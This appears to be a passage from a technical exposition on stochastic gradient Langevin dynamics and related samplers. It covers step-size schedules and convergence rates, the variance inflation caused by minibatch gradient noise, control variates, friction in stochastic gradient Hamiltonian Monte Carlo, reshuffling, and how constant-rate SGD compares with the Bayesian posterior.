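where λ is the largest eigenvalue of C, which one can estimate from the gradients in a minibatch. The left side is the ratio of gradient noise to injected noise in the noisiest direction. In the running example with S = 1 it equals 2,500h, so α = 0.1 requires h = 0.00004.

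Langevin dynamics explores the posterior by a random walk, so after k steps the noise has moved the parameters a distance of about √(kh). In the example, covering one posterior standard deviation takes about 0.01/h steps. With h at the threshold, that is 250 steps, or two and a half passes through the data. Welling and Teh estimate that crossing the posterior generally takes on the order of N/S steps, equivalent to processing the whole dataset. Larger minibatches permit larger steps, but each step uses proportionally more data.

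That estimate assumes that the posterior has a similar width in every direction. The narrowest direction limits the step size, and if the widest direction has 10,000 times the variance, crossing it takes about 10,000 times as many steps as crossing the narrowest. A preconditioning matrix that rescales both the gradient and the noise can reduce this difference in steps.

Samples taken late in a run are worth less than early ones, because small steps leave successive iterates close together. Welling and Teh therefore estimate the posterior mean of a quantity f by weighting each sample by its step size:

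E[f(θ)] ≈ Σ hₜ f(θ(t)) / Σ hₜ.

### The first experiments

The first test was a posterior with two parameters and two peaks. Welling and Teh drew 100 points from an equal mixture of two Gaussians, each with variance 2, one centred at θ₁ and the other at θ₁ + θ₂. The true values were θ₁ = 0 and θ₂ = 1, and the posterior has a second peak near θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = −1. They used one observation per step and 10,000 sweeps through the data, a million steps in all, while h fell from 0.01 to 0.0001. A plot of the samples closely matched the true posterior, including both peaks. The measured noise also went through the two phases, with gradient noise dominating first and injected noise later.

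They then applied logistic regression to a9a, a dataset of 32,561 census records with 123 features, using minibatches of 10. Over 50 runs, each trained on a random 80% of the data, test accuracy levelled off within one pass through the training data, and the joint probability of data and parameters levelled off within ten. Neither measure tests the spread of the samples, so this experiment shows that SGLD optimises quickly but not that it samples the posterior correctly.

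A third experiment does compare distributions. It applied independent component analysis, which separates mixed signals into their sources, to ten channels of magnetic brain recordings. SGLD produced 500,000 samples in 800 seconds. A Langevin sampler with full gradients and the Metropolis–Hastings test took 9,000 seconds for 100,000 samples, about 56 times as long per sample. The two samplers' results looked very similar in the two-dimensional slices of the posterior that Welling and Teh inspected. On artificial data in which some sources could not be identified, however, the posterior had several peaks and the two samplers gave clearly different estimates of the spread.

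### How fast the averages converge

Teh, Thiery and Vollmer (2014) replaced the informal argument with proofs in *Consistency and fluctuations for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics*. They show that the weighted average converges to the true posterior mean with probability one if the steps decrease to zero and have an infinite sum, even if the sum of the squared steps is also infinite. The gradient must also point towards the centre of the posterior from far away, without growing too fast. For a density proportional to exp(−θ⁴), the gradient grows so fast that a step taken far from the centre overshoots to the other side, the next step overshoots further, and the iterates can diverge.

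They also calculate the rate of convergence. Suppose that h is proportional to t^−γ and the run has n steps. The estimate has a random error and a systematic error, or bias, from the finite step size:

- The random error is of order 1/√(Σh), because the sum of the steps measures how far the process has run. This is n^(−(1−γ)/2).
- The bias is of order Σh²/Σh. For γ below ½ this is n^−γ.

A larger γ reduces the bias but increases the random error. At γ = 1/3 both are of order n^(−1/3), and no other exponent gives a faster rate. Ordinary Monte Carlo methods achieve n^(−1/2), so halving the error takes four times as many steps with those methods and eight times as many with SGLD. With the exponent of 0.55 from the mixture experiment, it takes about 22 times as many. Teh and colleagues attribute the slower rate to the shrinking steps, not to the minibatches.

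The schedule 1/t, which gave annealed SGD its fastest convergence to the minimum, is the slowest of these for sampling. The sum of its step sizes grows only as log n after n steps, so halving the error requires raising n to the fourth power, for example from a thousand steps to a trillion.

A simulation confirmed the theory on a problem close to the running example, the mean of 100 Gaussian observations with minibatches of 10. Among exponents between 0.1 and 0.5, the error fell fastest near 1/3. (The mean squared error fell as n^(−2/3), the square of the rate above, although the abstract of the paper gives n^(−1/3) for it.)

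These rates describe very long runs, but most people would use SGLD for only a few passes through the data. In a logistic regression with three parameters and 1,000 observations, tuned SGLD estimated a posterior variance more accurately than a Metropolis-adjusted sampler during the first few passes. But Teh and colleagues caution that their analysis typically does not cover posteriors with many dimensions or several peaks, and the posteriors of neural networks have both.

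Shrinking steps are especially limiting when there are several basins, because moving between them takes a long total time Σh and each new step adds less to it. Welling and Teh suggest holding the step constant once it is small enough that rejections would be negligible, or switching to another sampler. Ma and colleagues describe using a small constant step as accepting some bias in exchange for speed.

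### Noise to zero before or after time to infinity

Gradient descent is Langevin dynamics at T = 0. In the running example, a long gradient descent run gives the same result as the stationary distribution at a very low temperature, because the run ends at x̄ and the distribution concentrates there. With more than one minimum, the result can depend on whether the run time goes to infinity before or after the temperature goes to zero.

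In the earlier two-basin posterior, the first minimum has the higher density, but its basin holds only about 21% of the probability. At T = 1, a long enough run spends about 21% of its time in the first basin, wherever it started. If the temperature then goes to zero, the stationary distribution concentrates on the first minimum. If the temperature is zero from the start, the run never leaves its starting basin, so it ends at the second minimum if it started on that side.

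Flat directions have a similar effect without any barrier. Suppose a model estimates a mean as the sum of two parameters, a + b, each with a Gaussian prior of variance 1, and the weight decay scales with the temperature so that the prior is the same at every T. At T = 0 both parameters receive the same gradient, so a − b keeps its starting value. At any positive temperature, however small, a − b wanders and eventually follows its prior, a Gaussian with variance 2. Setting T = 0 and letting T approach 0 give the same predicted mean here, but in a nonlinear network, settings that fit the training data equally well can give different predictions for new inputs.

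Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks*, work out the consequences for very wide networks, whose predictions after training are often weighted sums over the training examples. The coefficients in the sum depend on a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two inputs. Taking time to infinity at a fixed temperature gives a posterior. In the "lazy" regime, where internal representations barely change, the posterior's kernel is that of the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP), the distribution over functions that random network weights produce. Taking the temperature to zero first gives gradient descent, whose kernel in the lazy regime is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). The NTK compares how the outputs for two inputs respond to small changes in the network's weights.

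The two kernels generally give different predictions. According to *Learning Curves for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), the noiseless result also retains a term that depends on the initial weights. Lauditi and colleagues derived another pair of kernels for networks whose representations do adapt to the data, and these again differ in the order in which the limits are taken. They compared their theory with a two-layer network of width 5,000, trained on 300 images from two classes. One adaptive kernel described the network trained with noise, and the other the network trained by gradient descent with weight decay.

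*Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning* (2025) recovers the NTK description from Langevin training either at zero temperature or at short times. Even with the right noise, a run that stops early may therefore still look like gradient descent instead of sampling the posterior.

### Langevin training as a theorist's model of SGD

Theories of feature learning, the process by which networks adapt their internal representations to a task, often replace SGD with Langevin training. This approach goes back at least to the early 2020s, and work from 2025 and 2026 has extended it. In *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning*, Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025) explain that theories that follow training through time can be accurate but are mathematically complex. With Langevin training, one can write down the stationary distribution and study the end state directly. They call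 their method SGLD, but it uses full-batch gradients and replaces the minibatch noise with Gaussian noise.

Their theory predicts that a two-layer network abruptly begins to align with its target function once the dataset is large enough. Networks of width 512 trained with this method showed this transition on sparse parity, a task in which the label depends on only a few of the inputs. The basic theory roughly predicted where learning starts but greatly underestimated the improvement that follows. Allowing a separate, learnable prior variance for each input coordinate corrected the underestimate.

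*A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (Bauer, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) uses the same approach to compare recurrent networks, which share weights across time steps, with ordinary deep networks, which have separate weights in each layer. When the learning signal is strong enough, only the recurrent networks develop representations that are correlated across time steps. The paper describes Langevin training as a "naive approximation" of SGD that replaces minibatch fluctuations with uncorrelated noise.

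SGD's noise differs from Langevin noise in two ways. Its covariance, C/S, differs between directions and changes as the parameters move, while Langevin noise has the same fixed variance in every direction. The spread of SGD's iterates also shrinks to zero as the learning rate falls, while Langevin noise keeps the spread of the Langevin iterates at the posterior's width. *Learning Curves for Deep Neural Networks* mentions arguments that SGD at a low learning rate approximately reaches the Langevin equilibrium if it runs long enough, but in the running example it does not, however long it runs.

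Theories that describe only the stationary state also leave out how training reaches it. Helias and colleagues say that such theories cannot address online learning, transfer learning or curriculum learning (in which the order of the examples matters). For the same reason, these theories leave out the effects of starting weights, learning-rate schedules and early stopping. When researchers test a theory on networks trained with Langevin noise, agreement confirms the calculation of the posterior but not its relevance to SGD.

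Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, also tested their theory with a standard optimiser. They studied how a small attention network, the kind of component used in language models, learns to copy the previous token. Their theory finds the attention pattern with the highest posterior probability for a given amount of data. They treat whether an optimiser reaches that pattern as a separate question. For the usual softmax attention, the theory predicts a sudden switch to copying when the training set grows to about 300 sequences in their setting. The switch appeared both with Bayesian sampling and with the optimiser Adam. However, training did not follow the slope of the theoretical landscape, so in this case the posterior predicted where training ended but not how it got there.

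## Sampling with a fixed step size, and how gradient noise distorts it

Shrinking the step size during the run makes SGLD accurate in the long run but slows it down, so most applications keep the step size fixed (Brosse, Moulines and Durmus, 2018, *The promises and pitfalls of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*). The gradient noise then does not weaken over time, and the iterates settle into a distribution wider than the posterior.

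### The covariance near a quadratic minimum

Place the minimum at zero and let the loss be quadratic with Hessian A. An SGLD step moves θ by −(hN/2) times the minibatch gradient, which is Aθ plus gradient noise with covariance C/S. It then adds Gaussian noise with covariance hI, where I is the identity matrix. If the iterates have covariance Σ before the step, their covariance afterwards is

(I − ½hNA) Σ (I − ½hNA) + hI + (h²N²/4S) C.

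In the stationary distribution this equals Σ again. Multiplying out and dividing by h gives

(N/2)(AΣ + ΣA) − (hN²/4) AΣA = I + (hN²/4S) C.

The term with AΣA is the error of taking finite steps, which remains even with exact gradients. It is negligible when the equivalent SGD rate ε = hN/2 is small compared with 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of A. What remains is

(N/2)(AΣ + ΣA) = I + (hN²/4S) C.

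Without the last term, the solution is the posterior covariance A⁻¹/N. Since C is a covariance matrix, the last term can only widen the distribution.

Mandt and colleagues print this equation with the factor hN/(2S) instead of hN²/(4S). Their factor would be right with the SGD rate ε in place of h, but their update defines the step size as h. In the running example of 100 observations, the printed factor is 50 times too small. Their conclusion that fixed-step SGLD overestimates the posterior covariance holds with either factor.

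In one dimension, the variance exceeds the posterior's by the fraction hN²C/(4S). Welling and Teh's sampling threshold keeps this fraction at a small value α, so α = 0.1 means the variance is 10% too large.

With several parameters, the distortion depends on the direction. If the model is correctly specified, so that C = A, the solution is

Σ = A⁻¹/N + (ε/2S) I.

Gradient noise then adds the same variance in every direction, which matters most where the posterior is narrow. With N = 100, S = 1, ε = 0.1 and eigenvalues of 1 and 0.01, the posterior variances are 0.01 and 1, and the noise adds 0.05 to each. The total variance is six times the posterior variance in the narrow direction and 5% above it in the wide one.

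### The running example at three step sizes

For the mean of 100 observations, the variance can be worked out exactly, without assuming small steps. With one observation per step, SGLD multiplies the distance from x̄ by 1 − ε, adds injected noise of variance h = 2ε/N, and adds gradient noise of variance ε². The stationary variance is therefore

v = (2/N + ε) / (2 − ε).

Dropping the 2/N gives plain SGD at the same constant rate, and dropping the ε in the numerator gives Langevin dynamics with full gradients. The posterior variance is 0.01.

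| SGD rate ε | Langevin step h | Full-gradient Langevin | SGLD | Plain SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.0105 | 0.0632 | 0.0526 |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.0101 | 0.0151 | 0.0050 |
| 0.001 | 0.00002 | 0.0100 | 0.0105 | 0.0005 |

At ε = 0.1, five sixths of SGLD's variance comes from the minibatches. Without the added Langevin noise, the samples would be almost the same, and in both cases the intervals for θ would be more than twice as wide as they should be. The finite step size alone causes much less error, since the full-gradient sampler's variance is only 5% off at the same ε. At ε = 0.001, SGLD's variance is also 5% off, but its samples stay correlated for about a thousand steps.

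### More data makes the mismatch worse

People usually set h in proportion to 1/N, which keeps the SGD rate ε fixed as the dataset grows. In the running example with ε = 0.1, going from 100 to 10,000 observations shrinks the posterior variance from 0.01 to 0.0001, while SGLD's variance falls only from 0.0632 to 0.0527. At 10,000 observations, SGLD's variance is more than 500 times the posterior variance and only about 0.2% larger than that of plain SGD.

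Brosse and colleagues prove that this happens well beyond Gaussian means. They assume that

- each observation's loss is convex, with bounded second, third and fourth derivatives,
- the summed loss is strongly convex, meaning that its curvature is everywhere above some positive bound, and this bound grows in proportion to N,
- h is proportional to 1/N, with a small enough constant.

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the root-mean-square distance that probability has to travel to turn one into the other. This distance between the stationary distributions of SGLD and SGD shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N. For Bayesian linear regression with one parameter, the distance between the stationary distribution of SGLD and the posterior stays above a positive constant however large N becomes.

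Langevin dynamics with full gradients comes within a distance of order 1/√N of the posterior, but so does a single point at the MAP estimate, because the posterior's own width is of order 1/√N. Comparing covariances is more informative. With full gradients, the covariance of the samples shrinks as 1/N, like the posterior's, with a relative error that depends on ε. With SGLD and SGD, the covariance stays of order ε as N grows. When the loss is not symmetric around its minimum, the excess spread also shifts the mean of the samples, so even a long run gives a biased average.

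They tested this shift on simulated data for a logistic regression with two parameters, at ten dataset sizes from 100 to 100,000. The step size fell roughly as 1/N. They averaged the results over 100 runs, each starting at an estimate of the posterior mode. With full gradients, the distance between the mean of the samples and the mode fell as 1/N. With SGLD and SGD, it levelled off at a constant. Strictly, this model satisfies the strong convexity assumption only if the parameters stay in a bounded region.

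The theorems don't cover neural networks, whose losses are not convex. But the mechanism requires only gradient noise and a restoring pull, so we have no reason to think networks are exempt.

### Smaller steps and larger batches

The formula for the variance suggests two simple repairs, reducing ε or increasing S. Their costs turn out to be the same. To keep the excess variance at a fraction α, the rate has to be ε = 2αS/(NC). The sampler forgets its position over about 1/(εA) steps, each of which uses S observations, so one roughly independent sample requires

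C/(2αA) passes through the data,

whatever the batch size. In the running example with α = 0.1 this is five passes, taken either as 500 steps with one observation or as 50 steps with ten.

Langevin dynamics with full gradients, run at the rate where its own finite-step error reaches 10%, also needs about five steps. Each step is one pass through the data, so minibatches save no computation at this accuracy. Brosse and colleagues cite bounds showing the same for plain SGLD in Wasserstein distance, and report that *The True Cost of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2017) reached a similar result for the mean squared error. Under their scaling rule, if h shrinks as N^−b and the batch size grows as N^a, any split with a + b = 2 keeps the accuracy under control with computation proportional to N.

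### Control variates

A control variate is a quantity with a known average that one subtracts to cancel noise. Here it is the gradient of the same observations at a fixed reference point, the minimum θ̂. The sampler replaces the minibatch gradient with the minibatch average of

∇ℓₙ(θ) − ∇ℓₙ(θ̂).

This estimate is still correct on average, because the full gradient at θ̂ is zero. In the running example, the difference is θ − x̄ for every observation, so a single observation gives the exact gradient. In general, some noise remains because the observations differ in curvature, but it is proportional to the distance from θ̂. At typical posterior distances, of order 1/√N, its variance is smaller than that of SGLD by a factor of order N. Brosse and colleagues confirmed this on covertype, a standard classification dataset, with 1,000 to 100,000 observations. The variance of the estimated gradient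 of the log posterior grew as N² for SGLD and as N with control variates.

The method must first find θ̂, which takes computation proportional to N, although an estimate with squared error of order 1/N is good enough. Each step also needs the gradients at θ̂, which one either stores or recomputes. After this preparation, the number of observations needed per sample no longer has to grow with N in the strongly convex setting, so the method preserves the advantage of minibatches.

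The control-variate method assumes that the sampler stays near one known minimum, θ̂. If a network moves to another basin, its gradients there are largely unrelated to those at θ̂, and subtracting the latter can add noise instead of removing it. Variants based on SAGA and a related method update the reference point during the run, but the detailed Wasserstein analysis available in 2018 again covered only strongly log-concave posteriors.

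### Friction in stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) samples a posterior by simulating a particle moving over a landscape. The particle's position is the parameters θ, and the landscape's height is the negative log posterior U. The particle starts with momentum r in a random direction and moves for many steps, speeding up as it descends and slowing down as it climbs. Because its momentum tends to preserve its direction, it covers distance faster than the random walk of Langevin dynamics. With full gradients and a Metropolis–Hastings test at the end of each trajectory, HMC samples the posterior exactly.

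With minibatch gradients, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo no longer samples from the correct distribution. *Stochastic Gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (Chen, Fox and Guestrin, 2014) proves that the gradient noise keeps adding energy that nothing removes, so the distribution of positions and momenta spreads out towards a uniform one. The Metropolis–Hastings test would correct this, but frequent tests use up the computation that minibatches save, and infrequent tests lead to many rejections because the energy drifts too far between them.

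Their solution is friction. With unit mass, step size s and one parameter, the updates are

- θ ← θ + s r
- r ← r − s Û′(θ) − s κ r + noise of variance 2s(κ − b̂).

Here Û′ is the minibatch estimate of the gradient of U, κ is a friction coefficient that the user chooses, and b̂ is an estimate of the gradient-noise term b. If Û′ has variance V, the minibatches add noise of variance s²V per step, which equals 2sb with b = sV/2. Friction removes energy at a rate set by κ, and the particle stays at temperature T = 1 if the total noise variance per step is 2sκ. The minibatches supply an estimated 2sb̂ of that variance, so the sampler adds only the remaining 2s(κ − b̂).

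If the estimate b̂ is wrong, the temperature becomes

T = 1 + (b − b̂)/κ.

Ignoring gradient noise (b̂ = 0) thus gives a posterior that is too hot by the fraction b/κ. This error vanishes as s goes to zero, since b is proportional to s. More friction also reduces it, but at high friction momentum no longer carries the particle along, and the method reduces to SGLD.

The method assumes that gradient noise is Gaussian, independent from step to step, and of known covariance. With many parameters, b̂ is a matrix. If the matrix is full, the computation per step grows with the cube of the number of parameters, so large models use a diagonal matrix, which requires about as much computation per step as SGLD. A finite step size still leaves some bias.

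Chen and colleagues checked the mechanism on targets they knew exactly. For a one-dimensional posterior with two peaks, HMC with noisy gradients and no accept-reject test gave a badly wrong distribution, while the version with friction came close to the target. On a two-dimensional Gaussian with correlation 0.9, the friction method estimated the covariance more accurately than SGLD did, using ten million samples, and its successive samples were much less correlated.

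### Drawing minibatches without replacement

The calculations so far assume that each minibatch is an independent draw. Most training code instead shuffles the data, makes one pass through them, and shuffles again. The gradient noise in successive steps is then negatively correlated, because an observation that has appeared cannot appear again until the next pass. If θ barely moves during a pass, the gradient errors in that pass add up to nearly zero.

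Shaw and Whalley (2025), in *Random Reshuffling for Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, solve the Gaussian-mean problem exactly for both ways of drawing. In the running example with one observation per step, their formulas give the following variances:

| SGD rate ε | Independent draws | Reshuffled, end of a pass | Reshuffled, average over a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.063 | 0.054 | 0.055 |
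| 0.01 | 0.0151 | 0.0104 | 0.0114 |

The benefit of reshuffling depends on x = εN/S, the learning rate times the number of steps in a pass. When x is small, gradient noise inflates the variance, averaged over a pass, by about x/2 with independent draws and about x²/6 with reshuffling. (The paper states the equivalent of x²/4, but summing its exact formula over the positions in a pass gives x²/6.) At ε = 0.1, x is 10, and the influence of the first observations in a pass fades long before the sampler reaches the last ones, so little of the noise cancels.

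For strongly convex losses, Shaw and Whalley prove that reshuffled SGLD reaches a Wasserstein distance δ from the posterior in order 1/δ steps, compared with 1/δ² in the best known bound for independent draws. In their experiments with logistic regression on two real datasets and one simulated one, reshuffling also gave a smaller error in the posterior mean. Reshuffling requires no extra computation and is often faster, since it reads memory in order. The sampler has no single stationary distribution, because its variance rises and falls within every pass.

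A related algorithm, SGWORLD, is designed to remove more of the error. In *Machine learning in and out of equilibrium*, Adhikari, Kabakçıoğlu and colleagues (2023) calculate that the noise variance accumulated over a pass through the data is of order ε⁴ when minibatches are drawn without replacement, compared with ε² with replacement. They also find that drawing without replacement changes the average path, as if the loss were slightly different. SGWORLD adds the Langevin noise once per pass and then corrects for this effect.

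For a regression with three parameters, Adhikari and colleagues calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the posterior, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. As the learning rate shrank, the divergence fell with the square of the rate for SGLD and with the sixth power for SGWORLD. Without the correction, SGWORLD was only marginally better than SGLD. These results come from a continuous-time equation that leaves out the finite-step error. That error is proportional to the rate even with exact gradients, so an actual run should improve less steeply. Adhikari and colleagues also have no efficient way to compute the correction for large networks.

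### Counting gradient noise as part of the injected noise

A sampler can measure gradient noise instead of suppressing it, and inject only the extra noise needed to sample from the posterior. Stochastic gradient Fisher scoring, a method from 2012, does this with a preconditioning matrix. Mandt and colleagues show that the best matrix is proportional to the inverse covariance of the gradient and injected noise combined. If the loss is quadratic and the noise is Gaussian with constant covariance, the stationary distribution is then the posterior, apart from the error due to the finite step size. The full matrix takes too much computation for a large network, and a diagonal approximation reintroduces some of the bias.

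The pseudo-Langevin sampler by Zambon, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Langevin Dynamics for Sampling of Feedforward Neural Networks Trained with Minibatches*, applies the same idea to Langevin dynamics with momentum and friction. It draws a series of minibatches to measure the variance of each component of the gradient, then reduces the injected noise in that component by the same amount. It makes four assumptions about the gradient noise:

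- It is Gaussian, by the central limit theorem.
- Correlations between its components are small enough to ignore.
- Its variance changes slowly, so that measuring it from time to time is sufficient.
- It makes up only a small part of the total noise.

If the last assumption holds, errors in the middle two do little harm because they affect only a small part of the noise. The sampler enforces the last assumption by adjusting the masses of the simulated particle, which doesn't change the target distribution. When the share of gradient noise in a component exceeds a threshold, the sampler makes that component heavier. The drawback is that heavier components move more slowly.

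Zambon and colleagues compared the sampler's equilibrium statistics with those of HMC, and ran the sampler on networks with more than a million parameters. They define the energy as the average loss plus a penalty, so the posterior for N observations corresponds to a temperature of 1/N on their scale. At that temperature the total noise is weak, and keeping gradient noise to a small share of it requires masses N times larger than at temperature 1. Accurate sampling at a higher temperature therefore doesn't show that the sampler would be equally fast on the posterior.

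### Microcanonical sampling

In Langevin dynamics and HMC, noise changes the particle's energy, which is why its strength has to match the friction. Microcanonical samplers avoid this by keeping the total energy fixed ("microcanonical" is the physicists' word for a system with constant energy). The particle moves at constant speed. The gradient and the noise only turn its direction u, a vector of length one:

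du = (I − uuᵀ) [∇log p(θ | D) dt/(d − 1) + η dW],

where d is the number of parameters, dW is random noise and η is its strength. The factor I − uuᵀ removes any part of the push that points along u, so the speed cannot change. In continuous time, the stationary distribution of θ is the posterior for any noise strength, as long as the noise is equally strong in every direction. No friction has to balance it.

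This suggests leaving out the injected noise and letting the minibatch gradient noise turn the particle instead. Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* that this samples the posterior in continuous time if the gradient noise is Gaussian, independent over time and equally strong in all directions. If its strength depends on the direction, the noise adds a systematic drift to the particle's motion, and the stationary distribution is no longer the posterior.

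They measured the effect on three ten-dimensional distributions with known moments, adding artificial noise to the gradients. Their error measure is the squared error in the estimated mean of θ², divided by the variance of θ². On one target, a Gaussian, the unmodified microcanonical sampler's error was 0.003 with equal noise in all directions and 0.502 with correlated noise. SGLD's error was 0.189 with the same correlated noise, so the microcanonical sampler can be worse than the method it is meant to replace.

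Their remedy rescales each parameter by a running estimate of the standard deviation of its gradient, which makes the noise more nearly equal across directions. On the Gaussian with correlated noise, this reduced the error from 0.502 to 0.055. When the noise was already equal, it raised the error slightly, from 0.003 to 0.006. The rescaling ignores correlations between parameters and treats the scales as constant, although they change as the particle moves, because the exact correction would take too much computation. Total energy should stay constant, so the amount it changes in a step indicates the numerical error, and the sampler uses this to choose the step size.

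## The spread of SGD at a constant learning rate, compared with the posterior

Constant-rate SGD has no injected noise, so its spread comes entirely from the minibatches. In the running example of 100 observations, with one observation per step, the variance of the iterates was 0.005 at a learning rate of 0.01 and 0.053 at a rate of 0.1. The posterior variance, 0.01, lies between the two, so some constant rate must reproduce it. Mandt and colleagues worked out how to find the best rate in general, and how close the match can be when there are many parameters.

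### Four premises and the covariance they imply

Their argument treats the late iterates as an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. This is the random motion of a particle that a linear force pulls towards a centre while Gaussian noise of constant strength pushes it about. SGD behaves this way under four premises:

1. The gradient noise is Gaussian with covariance C/S, since a minibatch gradient averages S independent terms.
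2. C is the same wherever the iterates go.
3. The steps are small enough for a continuous process to approximate them.
4. The loss is quadratic in that region, with a positive definite Hessian A.

With the minimum at zero, the stationary covariance Σ satisfies the same balance as for fixed-step SGLD, but without the injected noise:

Σ = (I − εA) Σ (I − εA) + (ε²/S) C.

Multiplying out and dividing by ε gives AΣ + ΣA − εAΣA = (ε/S) C. The third premise makes the term with AΣA negligible, which leaves

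ΣA + AΣ = (ε/S) C.

The spread is therefore proportional to ε/S, and more data does not narrow it unless the user also lowers ε or raises S.

Of the assumptions here, Gaussian noise is the least necessary for SGD. The equation for Σ uses only the covariance of the noise, and at a small learning rate each iterate is a sum of many small noise terms, which is nearly Gaussian even if the individual terms are not. Keslin and Wu (2026), in *Strong Gaussian Approximation of Constant Learning Rate SGD*, prove this for strongly convex losses, requiring only finite variance of the noise. They show that, after an initial stretch, the whole path of the iterates divided by √ε approaches an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process with the covariance above as ε shrinks.

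The error from the third premise is easy to calculate. *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (2026) proves that the exact stationary variance in one dimension is εC/(SA(2 − εA)). This is 1/(1 − εA/2) times the small-step value, so it is about 5% larger at εA = 0.1 and twice as large at εA = 1. At εA = 2 the iterates no longer reach a stationary distribution. *Learning Rate Decay Can Exponentially Accelerate SGD for Global Optimization* (2026) gives the same factor for several directions of equal curvature, and warns against equating the stationary distribution of SGD with that of Langevin diffusion.

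The other two premises require the iterates to stay in a small region around one minimum. Mandt and colleagues defend this by noting that the time a random process takes to leave a minimum typically grows exponentially with the height of the barrier around it. Even if the iterates do stay there, they can represent only the part of the posterior near that minimum. If the loss is not symmetric around the minimum, their mean is also displaced from it by an amount proportional to ε. If the minimum has flat directions, A is not positive definite and the argument does not apply.

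### The best single learning rate

Let D be the number of parameters. Near the minimum, the posterior and the stationary distribution of SGD are both Gaussians with the same centre, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the second to the first is

½ [N Tr(AΣ) − log det Σ − log det(NA) − D],

where Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Taking the trace of the covariance equation gives Tr(AΣ) = (ε/2S) Tr C. Since Σ is proportional to ε/S, its log determinant is D log(ε/S) plus a constant. Setting the derivative with respect to ε/S to zero gives the best rate,

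ε* = 2SD / (N Tr C).

In the running example with one observation per step, ε* = 2/100 = 0.02. The exact variance at this rate is 0.0101, within about 1% of the posterior's. With minibatches of 10, the best rate is 0.2 and the variance is 0.0111, because the larger steps satisfy the third premise less closely. With S = 100 independent draws, the formula gives ε* = 2, at which the iterates do not settle. The exact calculation gives a rate of 1, at which each step replaces θ with the mean of 100 draws with replacement, so every iterate is a bootstrap replicate.

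At the best learning rate, N Tr(AΣ) equals D, so N L exceeds its minimum by D/2 on average, just as it does under the posterior. Because the learning rate is a single number, tuning it can match this average excess but not the posterior's width in each direction separately.

### Two directions with different curvature

Suppose N = 100, S = 1 and the model is correctly specified, so that C = A, and let the curvatures be 1 and 100. The posterior variances are then 0.01 and 0.0001. The covariance equation gives Σ = (ε/2S) I, so the SGD iterates spread equally in both directions, whatever the learning rate. This is because the gradient noise is stronger in the steeper direction, by just enough to cancel the stronger pull towards the minimum.

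The best rate is 4/(100 × 101), about 0.0004, and gives a variance of about 0.0002 in both directions.

| Curvature | Posterior variance | SGD at the best constant rate | SGD with the best preconditioner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.0101 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.000101 |

The variance of the SGD iterates is twice the posterior's in the steep direction and one-fiftieth of it in the flatter direction, where an interval that holds 95% of the iterates covers only about 22% of the posterior probability. SGD is also a slow sampler. For estimating averages, it yields the equivalent of one independent sample about every 2/(εA) steps, which in the flatter direction is about 5,000 steps, or fifty passes through the data.

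The divergence that Mandt and colleagues minimise penalises samples where the posterior density is low more than it penalises missing spread, so the steep direction determines the learning rate. Minimising the divergence with its arguments swapped would instead match SGD's variance to the average posterior variance. By the small-step formula, SGD's variance would then be 0.005 in both directions, which is half the posterior variance in the flatter direction and fifty times too large in the steep one.

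### Preconditioning and momentum

A preconditioner is a matrix H that replaces the scalar learning rate, so that the step becomes θ ← θ − Hĝ. The covariance equation turns into

HAΣ + ΣAH = (1/S) HCH.

Mandt and colleagues show that the best choice of H is (2S/N) C⁻¹. This makes the right side 2H/N. Substituting Σ = A⁻¹/N makes the left side H/N + H/N, which is the same, so the stationary distribution has exactly the posterior covariance. This holds even if C ≠ A. In the two-curvature example, the step size is 0.02 in the flatter direction and 0.0002 in the steep one. The pull per step is therefore 0.02 in both directions, and one independent sample takes about one pass through the data.

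SGD would have to multiply every gradient by the inverse of C, which is difficult because C is so large. For a network with a million parameters, C has 10¹² entries, or four terabytes at four bytes each. At a minimum of the loss, the gradients of the N observations add up to zero, so the rank of C is at most N − 1. If the network has more parameters than observations, C therefore has no inverse. Mandt and colleagues suggest adding weak artificial noise in the directions where the gradients have no variance.

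A diagonal preconditioner, with entries 2S/(N Cₖₖ), is practical to compute, but how well it works depends on the coordinates. In the example above it is exact, because the two directions are the coordinate axes. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees makes both diagonal entries of C equal to 50.5, and the preconditioner then reduces to the best single learning rate.

Mandt and colleagues measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence for linear regression on wine ratings (4,898 observations) and protein structures (45,730), and for logistic regression on skin-coloured pixels (245,057). Lower values are better.

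| Method | Wine | Protein | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, single rate | 18.7 | 1000.9 | 0.471 |
| SGD, diagonal preconditioner | 14.0 | 678.4 | 0.921 |
| SGD, full preconditioner | 0.7 | 1.8 | 0.005 |
| SGLD, fixed step, no preconditioner | 2.9 | 4.5 | 0.905 |

They conclude that the quality of the preconditioner matters more than the artificial noise. The full preconditioner was far better than the diagonal one on all three datasets. But without a full preconditioner, the artificial noise made a large difference on two of them. SGLD, which needs no D × D matrix, reduced the divergence from 1000.9 to 4.5 on the protein data. The models had between 3 and 11 input features, so the experiment does not cover cases where the full matrix is too large to use.

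Momentum changes the size of the covariance but not its shape. If the velocity keeps a fraction 1 − μ of its value at each step, the covariance equation becomes ΣA + AΣ = (ε/μS) C. With the common setting μ = 0.1, the variance is ten times larger in every direction, so the best learning rate is ten times smaller. The iterates in the two-curvature example still form a round cloud.

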